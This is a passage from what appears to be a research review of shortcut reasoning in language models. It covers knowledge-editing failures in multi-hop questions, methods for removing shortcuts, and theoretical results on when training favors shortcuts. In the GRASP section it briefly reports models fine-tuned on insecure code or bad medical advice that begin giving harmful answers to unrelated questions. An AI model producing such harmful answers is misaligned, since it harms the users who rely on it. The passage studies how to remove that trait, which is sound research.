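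Shortcut failures fell in every case, but success rose much less. For LLaMA-2 with MEMIT, shortcut failures fell by 7.2 percentage points and success rose by 2.7. With MEND, shortcut failures fell by almost ten points, but success fell slightly. So erasing seems to have replaced the old answer with a different wrong one most of the time.

This is weaker evidence for shortcuts than it may appear, because the method selects neurons that make the old answer more probable. Erasing them should make that answer less common however the model reached it. Some of the neurons might only help the model write "Asia" after it has worked out Japan. A useful control would be to erase the same number of neurons that support the old answer in single-hop questions. If that reduced the failures just as much, the original result would be little evidence of a direct link.

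Because shortcuts are so common, Ju and colleagues consider it impractical to find and erase the neurons for every multi-hop fact. They also argue that pre-training builds the shortcuts too deeply into the model for anyone to remove them all afterwards, and conclude that a real remedy has to come from better pre-training.

The practical half of this argument is convincing. Suppose a model knows the citizenship of 1,000 people from the same country and 20 facts about that country. Those 1,020 atomic facts combine into 20,000 two-hop facts, any of which could have its own shortcut. The other half is an inference, because Ju and colleagues did not test any change to pre-training. Their estimate of the problem also assumes that an unchanged answer reveals a shortcut.

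### When an edit fails to spread

An edited model might keep saying "Asia" because the edit did not affect the part of the network that determines the continent. In that case the model still reasons in two steps, but the first step produces "Japan".

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen. In its experiments, ROME changes the fifth layer of a model with around 30. Suppose the edit concerns Japan's continent instead of the host. The word "Japan" doesn't appear in the question, so the model has to retrieve it internally, and may do so only after the edited layer. WISE, which stores new facts in a late layer, should have the opposite problem, because the model may complete the first hop before that layer. The results for Llama 3 8B fit this account. With ROME, the model answered 16.7% of questions correctly when the first hop was edited and 7.8% when the second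 was. With WISE, it answered 49.9% and 67.4% correctly. A shortcut from the head entity to the answer would not obviously produce this reversal.

Yao and colleagues also tested supposed shortcuts directly. They selected questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly even when the first relation was left out. For example, a model may give the right capital when the prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower but not "the country where it is located". Researchers often take this as a sign of a shortcut, and Biran and colleagues used a similar check to screen their questions. Yao and colleagues then edited the first fact with AlphaEdit, a newer method related to MEMIT. If the model had only linked the Eiffel Tower to Paris, it should have kept the old answer. Instead, about 65% of the answers changed to the new correct one.

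They conclude that the model often fills in the missing relation and then reasons as usual. This seems plausible for many of the questions, and it means a correct answer to an incomplete question is not good evidence of a shortcut. But AlphaEdit changes how the model represents the Eiffel Tower itself, which could alter a direct link along with the atomic fact. The other 35% are just as hard to interpret, because those edits may have failed to spread. AlphaEdit also scored only 10% on MQuAKE with the same model, so the selected questions were unusually easy to update. Similarly, Ju and colleagues found that most success rates were higher for questions whose entities often appear together. Both patterns might arise because models have learned famous entities better.

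*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that edits fail to spread. It distinguishes questions whose reasoning ends at the edited fact from questions whose reasoning must continue from it. If an edit makes someone a citizen of Japan, "Who is the head of state of her country?" is of the second kind, as is the Olympic question after a change of host. After fine-tuning, three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters recalled 97–100% of the new facts but correctly answered only about 30% of 213 such questions. With their original facts, they had correctly answered just over half of the same questions.

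Shi then examined the hidden state at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity, such as "the country she is a citizen of", at the layer where the second hop finishes using it. In Qwen2.5 7B, this state was closer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit, and in only 38% after fine-tuning. The model had learned to output "Japan", but in most questions the state used for the second hop was still closer to the old country.

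Shi then used activation patching to replace this state with the one the original model produces when it reads the new country's name in a neutral sentence. This raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the questions from 21–28% to 54–55%, depending on how Shi had edited the model. Accuracy was at most 20% when Shi inserted the state for the old country or an unrelated one. If a direct link from the person to the old head of state had determined most of the answers, replacing the country should have made little difference.

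Shi's result shows that many of these failures can be repaired without erasing a shortcut, but it doesn't rule out shortcuts. A strong intervention can override a shortcut that is also active, as Lindsey and colleagues' swap of Texas for California may have done. A useful next experiment would repeat the patching separately for questions whose head and answer entities often appear together and for those where they never do. If the old answer persisted after the patch mainly in the first group, that would be much better evidence for shortcuts than an unchanged answer alone.

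### Better edits, and edits that are shortcuts

If edits fail because they don't spread, researchers could try training the model to use the new fact. Yao and colleagues do this with small tasks. In one task for an edit to a person's citizenship, Japan is on page 6 of a book about countries and China is on page 72, and the model has to say which page shows that person's country of citizenship. With this method, called CaKE, Llama 3 8B answered 57% of MQuAKE questions correctly, compared with 18% with ROME and 12% with MEMIT.

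Shi found that this gain doesn't extend to the harder questions. In one set of 300 two-hop questions from MQuAKE, 241 end with the edited fact, so the answer is a name the model was just trained to output. Plain fine-tuning already gets 81–89% of these right. On the 213 questions that continue from the edited fact, CaKE scored 27–34%, about the same as plain fine-tuning.

Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, adds a term to the training loss:

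$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}$$

$h_t(d(s))$ is the edited model's state at layer $t$ after processing a description such as "the country of citizenship of $s$", and $e_t(o)$ is the original model's state at that layer after processing the new country's name. Making $h_t(d(s))$ resemble $e_t(o)$ should provide the right input for the second hop. Another term keeps the states for a few other people unchanged. Qwen2.5 edited with LEGIBLE answered 71% of the 213 questions correctly, compared with 54% for the original model with its original facts. LEGIBLE's training data contains no multi-hop questions.

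Other methods need extra information or prompting. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) describes an editor that receives all the other changed facts in a chain along with each edit. It scored 9.4% higher in relative terms than its best rival on MQuAKE, but an answer counted as a success if the model only rated it more probable than the old one. Zhong and colleagues' own method, MeLLo, leaves the weights unchanged and keeps edits in a separate list. It prompts the model to split each question into steps and check every step against the list. MeLLo worked far better than weight edits in their tests, but Yao and colleagues got only 16% with Llama 3 8B, which often didn't follow the required pattern.

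An edit can also create a shortcut. Liu, Xu and colleagues edited a model to change the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. When asked to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not", the edited model still answered "English". It did so even when they had edited it with the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not English". All nine editing methods they tried failed badly on negated questions across four datasets. The edits seem to have linked "Darrieux" to "English" largely regardless of the words in between, a subject-object association like the one between Obama and Chicago. It would be risky to conclude much about pre-training from how a model behaves after such an edit.

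### Removing shortcuts during fine-tuning or at test time

Editing deals with one fact at a time. Some researchers have instead tried to discourage whole types of shortcut while a model is learning a new task.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, developed a method called SART, which gives less weight to training examples that seem to teach a shortcut. It compares the gradient from each example with the average gradient from a set of validation examples that the shortcut can't solve. If the two point in different directions, learning from the example probably won't help with those cases. SART also checks how much of the gradient comes from the final answer and how much from the reasoning before it. The score is

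$$S = \max(0,\; 0.3 - A) + \max(0,\; R - 0.5)$$

where $A$ is the similarity between the two gradients, from −1 to 1, and $R$ is the share that comes from the answer. Each example then gets a weight of $e^{-3S}$. With $A = -0.1$ and $R = 0.7$, the score is 0.6 and the example has about 17% of its normal influence. SART also removes part of the gradient from suspicious examples, including any component that works against the validation examples.

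Cao and colleagues tested SART on three artificial tasks, using a model with 3.2 million parameters. One task was to decide whether two numbers add up to at least 10. In 70% of the training examples, the label followed a simpler rule, whether the first number was at least 5. On test cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, average accuracy across the three tasks rose from 19.4% with ordinary training to 87.9% with SART. The best of eleven other methods reached 54.6%.

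These are large gains, but the setting favored SART. It had 500 validation examples that followed the true rule, a quarter as many as in the training set, and none of the comparisons tested simply adding these to the training data. Many of the training labels also appear to have been wrong under the true rule. In the Olympic case, by contrast, "Asia" was the right answer when the model learned it, so SART would have had less information to work with.

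Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, don't need clean examples. They address a different kind of unwanted learning, in which a model picks up a trait that runs through its training data. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once as usual and finds the dominant direction of change in each weight matrix, described by two vectors $u$ and $v$. It then discards that model, starts again and removes this direction from every gradient $g$:

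$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^{\top}\rangle\, uv^{\top}$$

In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this reduced the share of harmful answers among coherent responses to general questions from 4.0% to zero. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, the share fell from 2.7% to 0.5%. A third model had shifted to the political right after training on financial posts from Reddit, and GRASP cut that shift by more than half.

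GRASP relies on the unwanted trait being much the same in every example, so that it dominates the change in the weights. Factual shortcuts vary too much for this, since a link between the Olympics and Asia has little in common with one between Fanta and Atlanta. GRASP is also meant to preserve whatever the model learned in pre-training, which would include the Olympic shortcut.

The last approach leaves the model as it is and changes the input. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, had models grade solutions to mathematics problems. Each prompt ended with the user's opinion, which said that the solution was correct, that it was incorrect or that the user was unsure. Their method asks the model about all three versions and averages the results:

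$$f(x) = \sum_{s} w_s\, M(\tau(x, s))$$

$\tau(x, s)$ is the input rewritten with opinion $s$, $M$ is the model's estimate that the solution is correct, and the weights $w_s$ add up to 1. The weights can be equal, or they can depend on the probability the model assigns to each version.

The researchers fine-tuned six models on data with a strong link between opinion and correctness, then tested them on data with the link reversed. They measured how well the models ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average rose from 0.06 to 0.73. The second task was to distinguish attorneys from paralegals in biographies, with gender as the shortcut, and the average rose from 0.27 to 0.93. These scores are close to or above those of models trained on balanced data. Models without fine-tuning improved from 0.11 to 0.61 on the mathematics task but only from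 0.76 to 0.79 on the biographies.

Like Ravuru and Srivastava's edits, averaging can't remove the Olympic shortcut, because it needs a cue that is separate from what the question asks.

The corrections differ a good deal in what they require and what they put at risk:

| Correction | Needed in advance | Extra cost | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing neurons | Each multi-hop question and its old answer | Gradient calculations for three wordings of every question | Slightly fewer correct answers for LLaMA-2 with MEND |
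| CaKE | The new fact and templates for practice tasks | About $20 of generated text for the whole dataset | Little on general benchmarks, but 61% of similar facts lost in Qwen2.5 |
| LEGIBLE | The new fact and a few other subjects with the same relation | Extra loss terms during each edit | 34% of similar facts lost in Qwen2.5 |
| SART | Validation examples without the shortcut | About 2.5 times the usual training cost | None found on three artificial tasks |
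| GRASP | A dataset where one unwanted trait dominates | A second round of fine-tuning | Score on the coding task down from 93.9% to 92.3% |
| Averaging over inputs | The shortcut and all its possible values | One model call per value, plus the rewriting | None to the model, but its probabilities can become less accurate |

"Similar facts" are facts the model knew before the edit that have the same relation as the edited one, such as other people's citizenship. The losses are from Shi's tests, in which plain fine-tuning lost 58%, about as bad as CaKE. ROME can do wider damage. Yao and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen2.5's score on a set of school math problems from 82% to 72%.

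Only the first three corrections in the table change facts from pre-training, and all of them work on one fact or question at a time. This supports Ju and colleagues' view that nobody could remove the shortcuts from a whole model this way. But LEGIBLE's results suggest that removing them may matter less than Ju and colleagues thought, since a well-written edit often led to the right answer without anyone first looking for a shortcut.

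### Whether early shortcuts make later learning harder

Corrections after pre-training would be less promising if a shortcut, once learned, made it harder to learn the proper method. *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) studied this with BERT and ALBERT, a variant that uses the same weights in every layer. The models solved puzzles in which each line defines a symbol by keeping or flipping the value of another symbol. The lines formed a chain but were in random order, so the models had to work out the sequence.

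Both models learned to solve chains of four steps perfectly. On chains of five and six steps, ALBERT still did well but BERT was at chance. When trained on two new sets of puzzles with the same structure, ALBERT learned each one faster than the last. BERT benefited less from its earlier training, and one of its four training runs failed to learn the new puzzles at all. In smaller versions of the models, ALBERT attended mostly to the preceding line, as a step-by-step method would require. BERT's later layers focused on a single token in the first line, which the researchers interpret as a shortcut.

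Both models forgot the old puzzles almost completely when they learned new ones. Mixing in just 1% of the old examples prevented this, but it didn't teach the models to solve puzzles that combined several sets. On five-step combined puzzles, the small ALBERT scored nearly 60%, compared with 85% when it had trained on combined puzzles from the start. When the researchers added combined puzzles gradually, ALBERT caught up with the version that had seen them from the start, but BERT did not catch up with its equivalent. The researchers conclude that BERT's early shortcut had become entrenched.

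If language models behave the same way, the order of training matters, and good examples may come too late to undo a shortcut. The experiment is only a first indication, because the puzzles are tiny and artificial, and the researchers inferred the shortcut from attention patterns without intervening on them. BERT and ALBERT also differ in architecture, so BERT might have struggled with the combined puzzles even if it had never learned a shortcut.

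## Mathematical results on when training produces shortcuts

Experiments on a finished model can reveal a shortcut, but they can't establish that training had to produce it, or that different data would have prevented it. Researchers can sometimes prove such claims when the model and task are simple enough. The existing proofs concern toy problems with binary digits, lamp switches and meaningless tokens. They identify what makes training favor a shortcut, and one of them makes a common test for latent reasoning less conclusive.

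### Right labels from wrong concepts

The most developed theory comes from neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with fixed logical rules. In a typical system, a neural network identifies concepts in an image, such as a red light or a pedestrian. A rule written by people then turns those concepts into a decision, such as "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". The training data usually contains only images and correct decisions, without labels for the concepts in each image.

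Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define a reasoning shortcut in this setting as an assignment of concepts that fits the training labels as well as possible but isn't the true one:

$$\mathcal{L}(p) = \max_{p'} \mathcal{L}(p') \quad \text{and} \quad p(C \mid X) \neq p^*(G \mid X)$$

Here, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how well the system predicts the training labels, $p(C \mid X)$ describes the concepts the network detects in an image $X$, and $p^*(G \mid X)$ describes the concepts actually present. The first condition excludes ordinary mistakes, which longer training or more examples could correct. A shortcut already fits the labels perfectly, so replacing it would not improve $\mathcal{L}$. *Right for the Right Reasons (2025)* attributes the problem to the labels being only a proxy for the true concepts.

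Suppose the network mistakes every pedestrian for a red light. The car still makes the right decision, because it must stop for both. If engineers install the same network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive at pedestrians.

This differs from the Olympic shortcut because the car applies the right rule to the wrong concepts, whereas a model that links the Games directly to Asia may know all the right facts but skip the step that combines them. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) suggest that the shortcuts found with HotpotQA are closer to a related problem, in which a system has to learn both the rule and the concepts and gets the rule wrong, but they consider the exact connection an open question. In both cases, correct answers alone don't determine how the system reasons.

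The clearest example is XOR. The network sees images of two binary digits, and the label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose it reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0:

| Digits in the image | Digits as read | True XOR | XOR as read | True sum | Sum as read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
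| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The network misreads both digits in every row but still gets every XOR label right. More data wouldn't help, since the table already contains every possible input. If the label is the sum of the digits instead, the same misreading gives wrong answers in the first and last rows, so training will correct it.

Marconato and colleagues derived a formula for the number of shortcuts in a task like this. With the correct reading left out, it is

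$$\sum_{\alpha} \mathbb{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g\} - 1$$

Here $g$ is a true pair of digits, $\alpha$ is a way of reading the pairs, and $\beta$ is the rule that turns a pair into a label. The sum counts every $\alpha$ that keeps all the labels right, and the formula subtracts one for the correct reading. For XOR there are $4^4 = 256$ ways of reading the four pairs. The network can read 00 and 11 as either of those two pairs without changing a label, and it can do the same with 01 and 10. So 16 readings keep every label right, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

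If the network has to read each digit separately and in the same way, the swap in the table is the only shortcut left. Using the sum as the label rules out the swap, but without this restriction other shortcuts remain. A network that reads both digits together could mistake 01 for 10 and still get every sum right, and the formula gives three such shortcuts. A label that differs for every pair, such as twice the first digit plus the second, leaves no shortcuts. The number of shortcuts therefore depends on the design of the network as well as on the labels.

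Whether training produces shortcuts also depends on which combinations appear in the training set. Suppose the digits run from 0 to 9 and the training set contains only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut. The first forces the network to read 5 correctly, and the other sums then force it to read 4, 3 and 2 correctly.

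Marconato and colleagues also recommend training on several tasks that share the same concepts. In the example with two sums, they propose adding the product of the digits as a second label and conclude that only the correct reading then remains. The product does rule out the misreading above, because 3 × 6 is 18, not 20. But a network that swaps 4 and 5 would still get the right sum and product. Shortcuts are evidently easy to miss by hand, so it helps to use software such as countrss, which estimates their number automatically.

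When the count is zero, and under some further assumptions about how the system handles uncertainty, any network that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the right concepts. A network that fits them almost perfectly gets a weaker guarantee. Wang and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for tasks like the sum, the error on concepts is at most of the order of

$$(\text{error on labels})^{1/k}$$

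where $k$ is the number of digits in each input. With two digits, a label error of 1% is compatible with a concept error of roughly 10%, give or take a constant factor.

A count above zero means only that a shortcut exists. It doesn't tell us whether training will find the shortcut or the intended solution.

### Imitating a step-by-step process

A model can also get the right answer without following the intended steps at all. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. An automaton is a simple machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and updates its state each time it reads a symbol. One example is a lamp with a push switch, where 1 means a push and 0 means no push. The task is to read a sequence such as 1, 0, 1, 1 and work out whether the lamp is on at the end.

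Tracking the lamp after every symbol takes 100 steps for 100 symbols, which is too many for a 12-layer transformer that does one step per layer. The transformer can instead work out the joint effect of each pair of neighboring symbols, then of each group of four, then of eight, and so on. Seven rounds are enough for 100 symbols, because $2^7 = 128$. Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that a transformer can simulate any automaton this way, with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length.

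For many automata, they proved that a fixed number of layers is enough however long the sequence is. The lamp is one of these, because a model can count the 1s and check whether the total is odd. For harder automata, such as one that tracks arbitrary reorderings of five objects, a fixed number of layers would be enough only if two classes of computational problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, were the same. Complexity theorists generally believe they are not.

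Each of these methods gives the right answer for every sequence it was built to handle, so none is a reasoning shortcut in the sense of a route that fails when conditions change. Liu, Ash and colleagues found that the versions shallow transformers learned in training did fail in this way. The transformers did very well on new sequences like the training ones, but worse on sequences that were longer or contained a different mix of symbols.

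In the lamp example, if each of 100 symbols is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the number of 1s will almost always be between 35 and 65. A network can pass any in-distribution test by learning which totals in that range are odd. Training gives it no practice with a total of 12 or 90 and doesn't require it to learn a rule that covers them. A model that tracked the lamp symbol by symbol wouldn't have this problem, because each step is the same whatever the total. Having the models write out the state after each symbol and attend mainly to recent symbols pushed them towards this method, and they then did much better on longer sequences.

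This gives a reason to expect shortcuts whenever a model has to answer immediately. A fixed number of layers can't perform an unlimited number of steps, so on long enough problems the model must either compress the steps or fail. This argument doesn't apply directly to the Olympic question, which has only two steps and would fit easily into the layers of any modern model.

### How varied data can favor the general method

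*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about which method a model learns in training when a shortcut and a general method both fit all the data. The model is trained on a copying task. A special "trigger" token appears twice in a sequence of otherwise random tokens, and the model has to predict the token after the second trigger, which is always the same as the token after the first.

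In the training data, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger equals the number between the copied token (the answer) and the second trigger. This number is the gap, $\ell$. With a gap of 3, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9. In general, the second trigger is at position $T = 2\ell + 3$ and the answer at position $(T+1)/2$.

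A model can therefore solve the task in two ways. It can find the earlier occurrence of the trigger and copy the next token, as an induction head does. (Researchers first described these attention mechanisms in real language models.) Or it can use a positional shortcut, ignoring the trigger and copying the token halfway along. Both methods get every training example right. If a test sequence instead has one irrelevant token before the first trigger and five before the second, the second trigger is still at position 9. The shortcut therefore still copies the token at position 5, but the correct token is now at position 3.

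Kawata and colleagues worked out how the first step of training changes the model's attention. Every example strengthens the induction head, because the same rule works for all of them. Among the positional links, each example strengthens only the one for its own gap. An example with a gap of 3 trains the model to attend from position 9 to position 5, which does not help when the gap is 4 and the model must attend from position 11 to position 6.

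Short sequences have more influence on both. The model initially spreads its attention evenly, so each token in a short sequence gets a larger share. This makes an example's influence roughly proportional to $1/\ell$. If $q_\ell$ is the proportion of training sequences with gap $\ell$, the strongest positional link compares with the induction head as

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \; q_\ell / \ell}{\sum_\ell \; q_\ell / \ell}$$

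Kawata and colleagues call this the max-sum ratio. These are its values for a few training sets:

| Gaps in the training data | Calculation | R |
|---|---|---|
| A single gap | – | 1 |
| 1 to 4, equally often | 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) | 0.48 |
| 10 to 13, equally often | 1/10 ÷ (1/10 + 1/11 + 1/12 + 1/13) | 0.28 |
| 1 to 4, in proportions of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% | 0.1 ÷ 0.4 | 0.25 |

The last three training sets each have four different gaps. When gaps of 1 to 4 are equally common, the gap of 1 accounts for nearly half the total influence, so its positional link stays strong. Influence is spread almost evenly across gaps of 10 to 13, and also across gaps of 1 to 4 when the longer ones are more common.

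The theorem is that if $R$ is below a certain threshold, the trained model copies correctly for any combination of gaps that fits within its maximum length. If $R$ is above a second, higher threshold, the model fails on some sequences with unequal gaps. Both thresholds are of order $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of different trigger tokens. The theorem doesn't give their exact values, so we can't use it to determine whether an $R$ of 0.48 is low enough for a particular model.

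Adding triggers makes the general method harder to learn because the model needs a separate induction link for each one. With ten triggers, each induction link gets about a tenth of the training signal, but the positional links keep their full strength because they work for any trigger. More diverse data therefore doesn't always discourage shortcuts. Varying the gaps does here, because it breaks the pattern that the shortcut relies on.

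Longer gaps can help far more than a wider range of gaps. If the gaps are equally common and start at 1, the training data needs more than 12,000 different gaps to bring $R$ down to 0.1. If they start at 10, it needs only 17. Longer sequences take more compute to process, so Kawata and colleagues also calculated which mix of gaps requires the least compute for a given number of triggers, taking $1/N$ itself as the threshold. In that mix, the gaps run from 1 to $N$ and each gap's frequency is proportional to its length, as in the last row of the table.

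The proof depends on strong simplifications. The model has one layer of attention, and each of its two weight matrices is updated in a single large training step. Each input also includes the identity of the previous token, without which a transformer would normally need two layers to form an induction head. The researchers therefore also trained a three-layer transformer in the usual way, with a single trigger. It also copied better and made fewer positional errors as the gaps became more varied, but the change was more gradual than in the one-layer model.

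The result fits Ko and colleagues' finding that BERT learned to rely on the answer's position when the answer was always in the first sentence. Factual shortcuts fit the result less easily, because the Olympic shortcut depends on a link between two particular entities rather than a position.

### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) prove a result about two-hop questions in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*. They start from the kind of failure that Balesni and colleagues found, in which models couldn't combine "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" without writing out the steps.

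Lin and colleagues blame a gap between inputs and outputs. The model has to produce "Hay" in the first fact but reads it in the second, and nothing in the training data requires it to treat the two as the same entity. They checked this with activation patching on a GPT-2 model trained on artificial facts. After the model processed "Russ, spouse", they took the hidden state that should represent Hay and inserted it in place of "Hay" in "Hay, birthplace". The model couldn't produce the birthplace at all.

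Their remedy, called an identity bridge, is to add one training example for each bridge entity, with the entity as both the input and the correct output. For example, the input "Hay" has the output "Hay". With these examples, models could answer two-hop questions even though the training data contained none. In the simplest version of the task, where each person has only one relation, accuracy was close to perfect.

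#### How the model finds the answer

This looks like a model that has learned to reason in two steps. To find out, the researchers analyzed a much simpler model that succeeds and fails under the same conditions. It amounts to a table $W$ with a row for each input token and a column for each possible output. To answer a question, the model adds up the rows for the tokens in it. The score for an answer $c$ to a question about head entity $a$ with relations $r_1$ and $r_2$ is

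$$\text{score}(c) = W_{a,c} + W_{r_1,c} + W_{r_2,c}$$

This model can't reason in two steps, because it never computes an intermediate result. In the simplest task, the two relations are the same in every question, so they can't make the model answer Showing for Russ and a different city for someone else. If the model gives the right city, the information must be in $W_{a,c}$, a direct link between Russ and Showing, even though the two never appear together in the training data.

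The link comes from a general tendency of training. Many different tables would fit the same training examples. With a model of this kind, gradient descent (the usual training method) tends towards the one that solves

$$\min_W \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W \rVert_*^2 \quad \text{with every right answer ahead by at least 1}$$

The quantity $\lVert W \rVert_*$, called the nuclear norm, tends to be small when the table has low rank, meaning that all its rows can be built from a few patterns. Training therefore favors tables whose rows share patterns.

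The effect is visible in a small part of the table, if we leave out the relations and require a score of at least 1 wherever a training example asks for one:

| Input | Score for Hay | Score for Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Russ | 1 (his spouse) | no training example |
| Hay | 1 (identity bridge) | 1 (birthplace) |

If the model leaves the empty cell at 0, the two rows differ and the table's nuclear norm is $\sqrt{5}$, about 2.24. If it fills in a 1, the rows are identical and the norm falls to 2. The lowest-norm way to give Russ a high score for Hay is therefore to copy Hay's whole row, which also gives Russ a score for Showing.

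Without the identity bridge, Hay's score for Hay can also be 0. The table then has a 1 for Russ and Hay, a 1 for Hay and Showing, and 0s elsewhere. Its norm is 2, and adding only a link from Russ to Showing would increase it, so training does not favor that link.

The full proof includes the relations and all the entities. The right answer gets the highest score for every unseen two-hop question if there are identity bridges and enough entities, but for none without identity bridges. Unlike Kawata and colleagues, who studied the first step of training, Lin and colleagues studied the solution that training eventually approaches. Both of their theorems apply only to the additive model and the task with one relation per person, and depend on a technical assumption about the form of the solution.

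#### A direct link that no text contains

This result complicates tests for latent reasoning that use questions whose head and answer entities never appear together in the training text. A correct answer shows that the model used both facts, but Lin and colleagues show that it could have combined them during training and stored the result as a direct link. It would then answer the question without any reasoning.

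The difference would matter when a fact changes. Suppose Russ remarries and researchers edit only his row's score for Hay. His score for Showing doesn't change, so the additive model may still name Showing as his spouse's birthplace. This is the same failure as answering "Asia" after the Games have moved to France, even though here no text mentioned the head and the answer together. Editing and activation patching can detect such a link, but searching the training data can't.

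It is less clear that real transformers work this way. In the simplest task, GPT-2's output scores showed the same structure as the additive model's, including the direct links. Both models also got worse as the task became more complex. Lin and colleagues measured complexity by the number of first relations each head entity has. Russ has only a spouse at a complexity of 1, but at 9 he might also have a teacher, an employer, a neighbor and so on, each with their own birthplace.

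This is hard to do with direct links, because Russ is now linked to nine cities and the model has to choose the right one for "teacher". In the additive model, the row for "teacher" is the same for everyone, so it can't easily single out the birthplace of Russ's teacher. Accuracy on unseen questions fell steadily as complexity rose from 1 to 9, and it did the same in three 12-layer models built like Meta's LLaMA, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma. A model that found the teacher first and then looked up the birthplace should lose much less accuracy from the extra relations, so the decline is reasonable evidence for direct links. It isn't conclusive, because a more complex task also has more facts to learn.

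Starting with smaller random weights and using stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, both made GPT-2 more robust. In these models, the hidden state after "Russ, spouse" moved closer to the state for "Hay" in deeper layers, as real two-step reasoning would require. Lin and colleagues showed this with t-SNE, which plots hidden states in two dimensions and can distort distances, so the evidence is suggestive. Still, the same data may lead to a direct link or to something more like reasoning, depending on how strongly training favors simple solutions.

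The remedy also has practical limits. When the researchers removed or corrupted some of the identity examples, accuracy closely tracked the proportion left intact. Models apparently needed an example for each entity, rather than learning a general rule that an entity is the same whether it is an input or an output. Even with identity bridges, the additive model could answer three-hop questions only after it had also trained on the two-hop questions that make up the chain.

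### From toy tasks to pre-trained models

A language model trained on ordinary text may not need artificial identity bridges, since such text often repeats names. Lin and colleagues found that saved checkpoints of an OLMo-2 model could reliably repeat the names of bridge entities when prompted. This fits Balesni and colleagues' suggested reason why Llama could combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one. But repeating a name is only indirect evidence, because an induction head can copy a word without connecting it to anything the model has learned about the entity.

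Lin and colleagues also looked for direct links in larger pre-trained models. They fine-tuned the models on single-hop facts from an existing set of two-hop questions, then gave them prompts that named a novel and continued with "was born in the city of", without mentioning the author. After fine-tuning, the probability of the right city rose a good deal for questions the models had newly learned to answer, but only slightly for those they still got wrong.

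They interpret this as a direct link from the novel to the city. Yao and colleagues' editing experiment suggests another explanation, because their models often seemed to fill in a missing relation and then reason as usual. A model that did this would also name the right city more often after learning the two facts better. Changing the novel's author after fine-tuning would be a better test. If the model kept naming the old author's birthplace even though it could state the new author and that person's birthplace, the direct link would be the likelier explanation.

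Marconato and colleagues expect pre-training to prevent some shortcuts, because a model has to use the same concepts for many purposes. Similarly, a network that has to predict sums as well as XOR would get some sums wrong if it swapped 0 and 1. They consider this effect of pre-training plausible but don't prove it, and they note that large models that handle both images and text still misidentify some basic visual concepts.

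The main obstacle to applying these results to pre-training is the difference in training data. In the two-hop experiments, no training example stated a combined fact, so a model could get the answer only by combining the separate facts. Ordinary text contains combined facts, such as "The next Olympic Games will be in Asia", and pre-training rewards a model for learning them directly. None of these theorems covers a model that can either memorize a combined fact or work it out.

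Kawata and colleagues' comparison suggests that it might matter how many questions a fact helps answer. The fact that Japan is in Asia helps with every question that goes through Japan, whereas a link between the Games and Asia helps with only one. By analogy, models should be most likely to learn to compose facts when many head entities share a bridge and the text rarely states the combined facts. Birth years fit this description very well, yet GPT-4o did far worse on SOCRATES questions with a year as the bridge than on those with a country, so the analogy must leave out something important.

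## Training small models from scratch on altered data

Researchers can study how a model learns from a mixture of atomic and combined facts by training it only on facts about a small invented world. They know exactly which facts the training data contains and in what combinations, and they can change one feature of the data and train again. Most of these models are about the size of GPT-2, whose smallest version has 124 million parameters, so a training run takes hours or days.

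### Composition after very long training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented a world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity has 20 relations to randomly chosen entities, which makes 40,000 atomic facts. The training data included all of them, in the form "Russ, spouse, Hay" but with meaningless tokens instead of names. It also included two-hop facts such as "Russ, spouse, birthplace, Showing", which the researchers built from a random 95% of the atomic facts. Those atomic facts are "practiced", meaning they appear in training both alone and in combinations, while the 5% that appear only alone are "isolated".

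Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer that, after about 14,000 steps, got over 99% of the training data right but had never scored above 9.2% on new combinations of practiced facts. As they kept training it on the same data, its accuracy on new combinations slowly rose, coming close to 100% after around 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this late improvement grokking.

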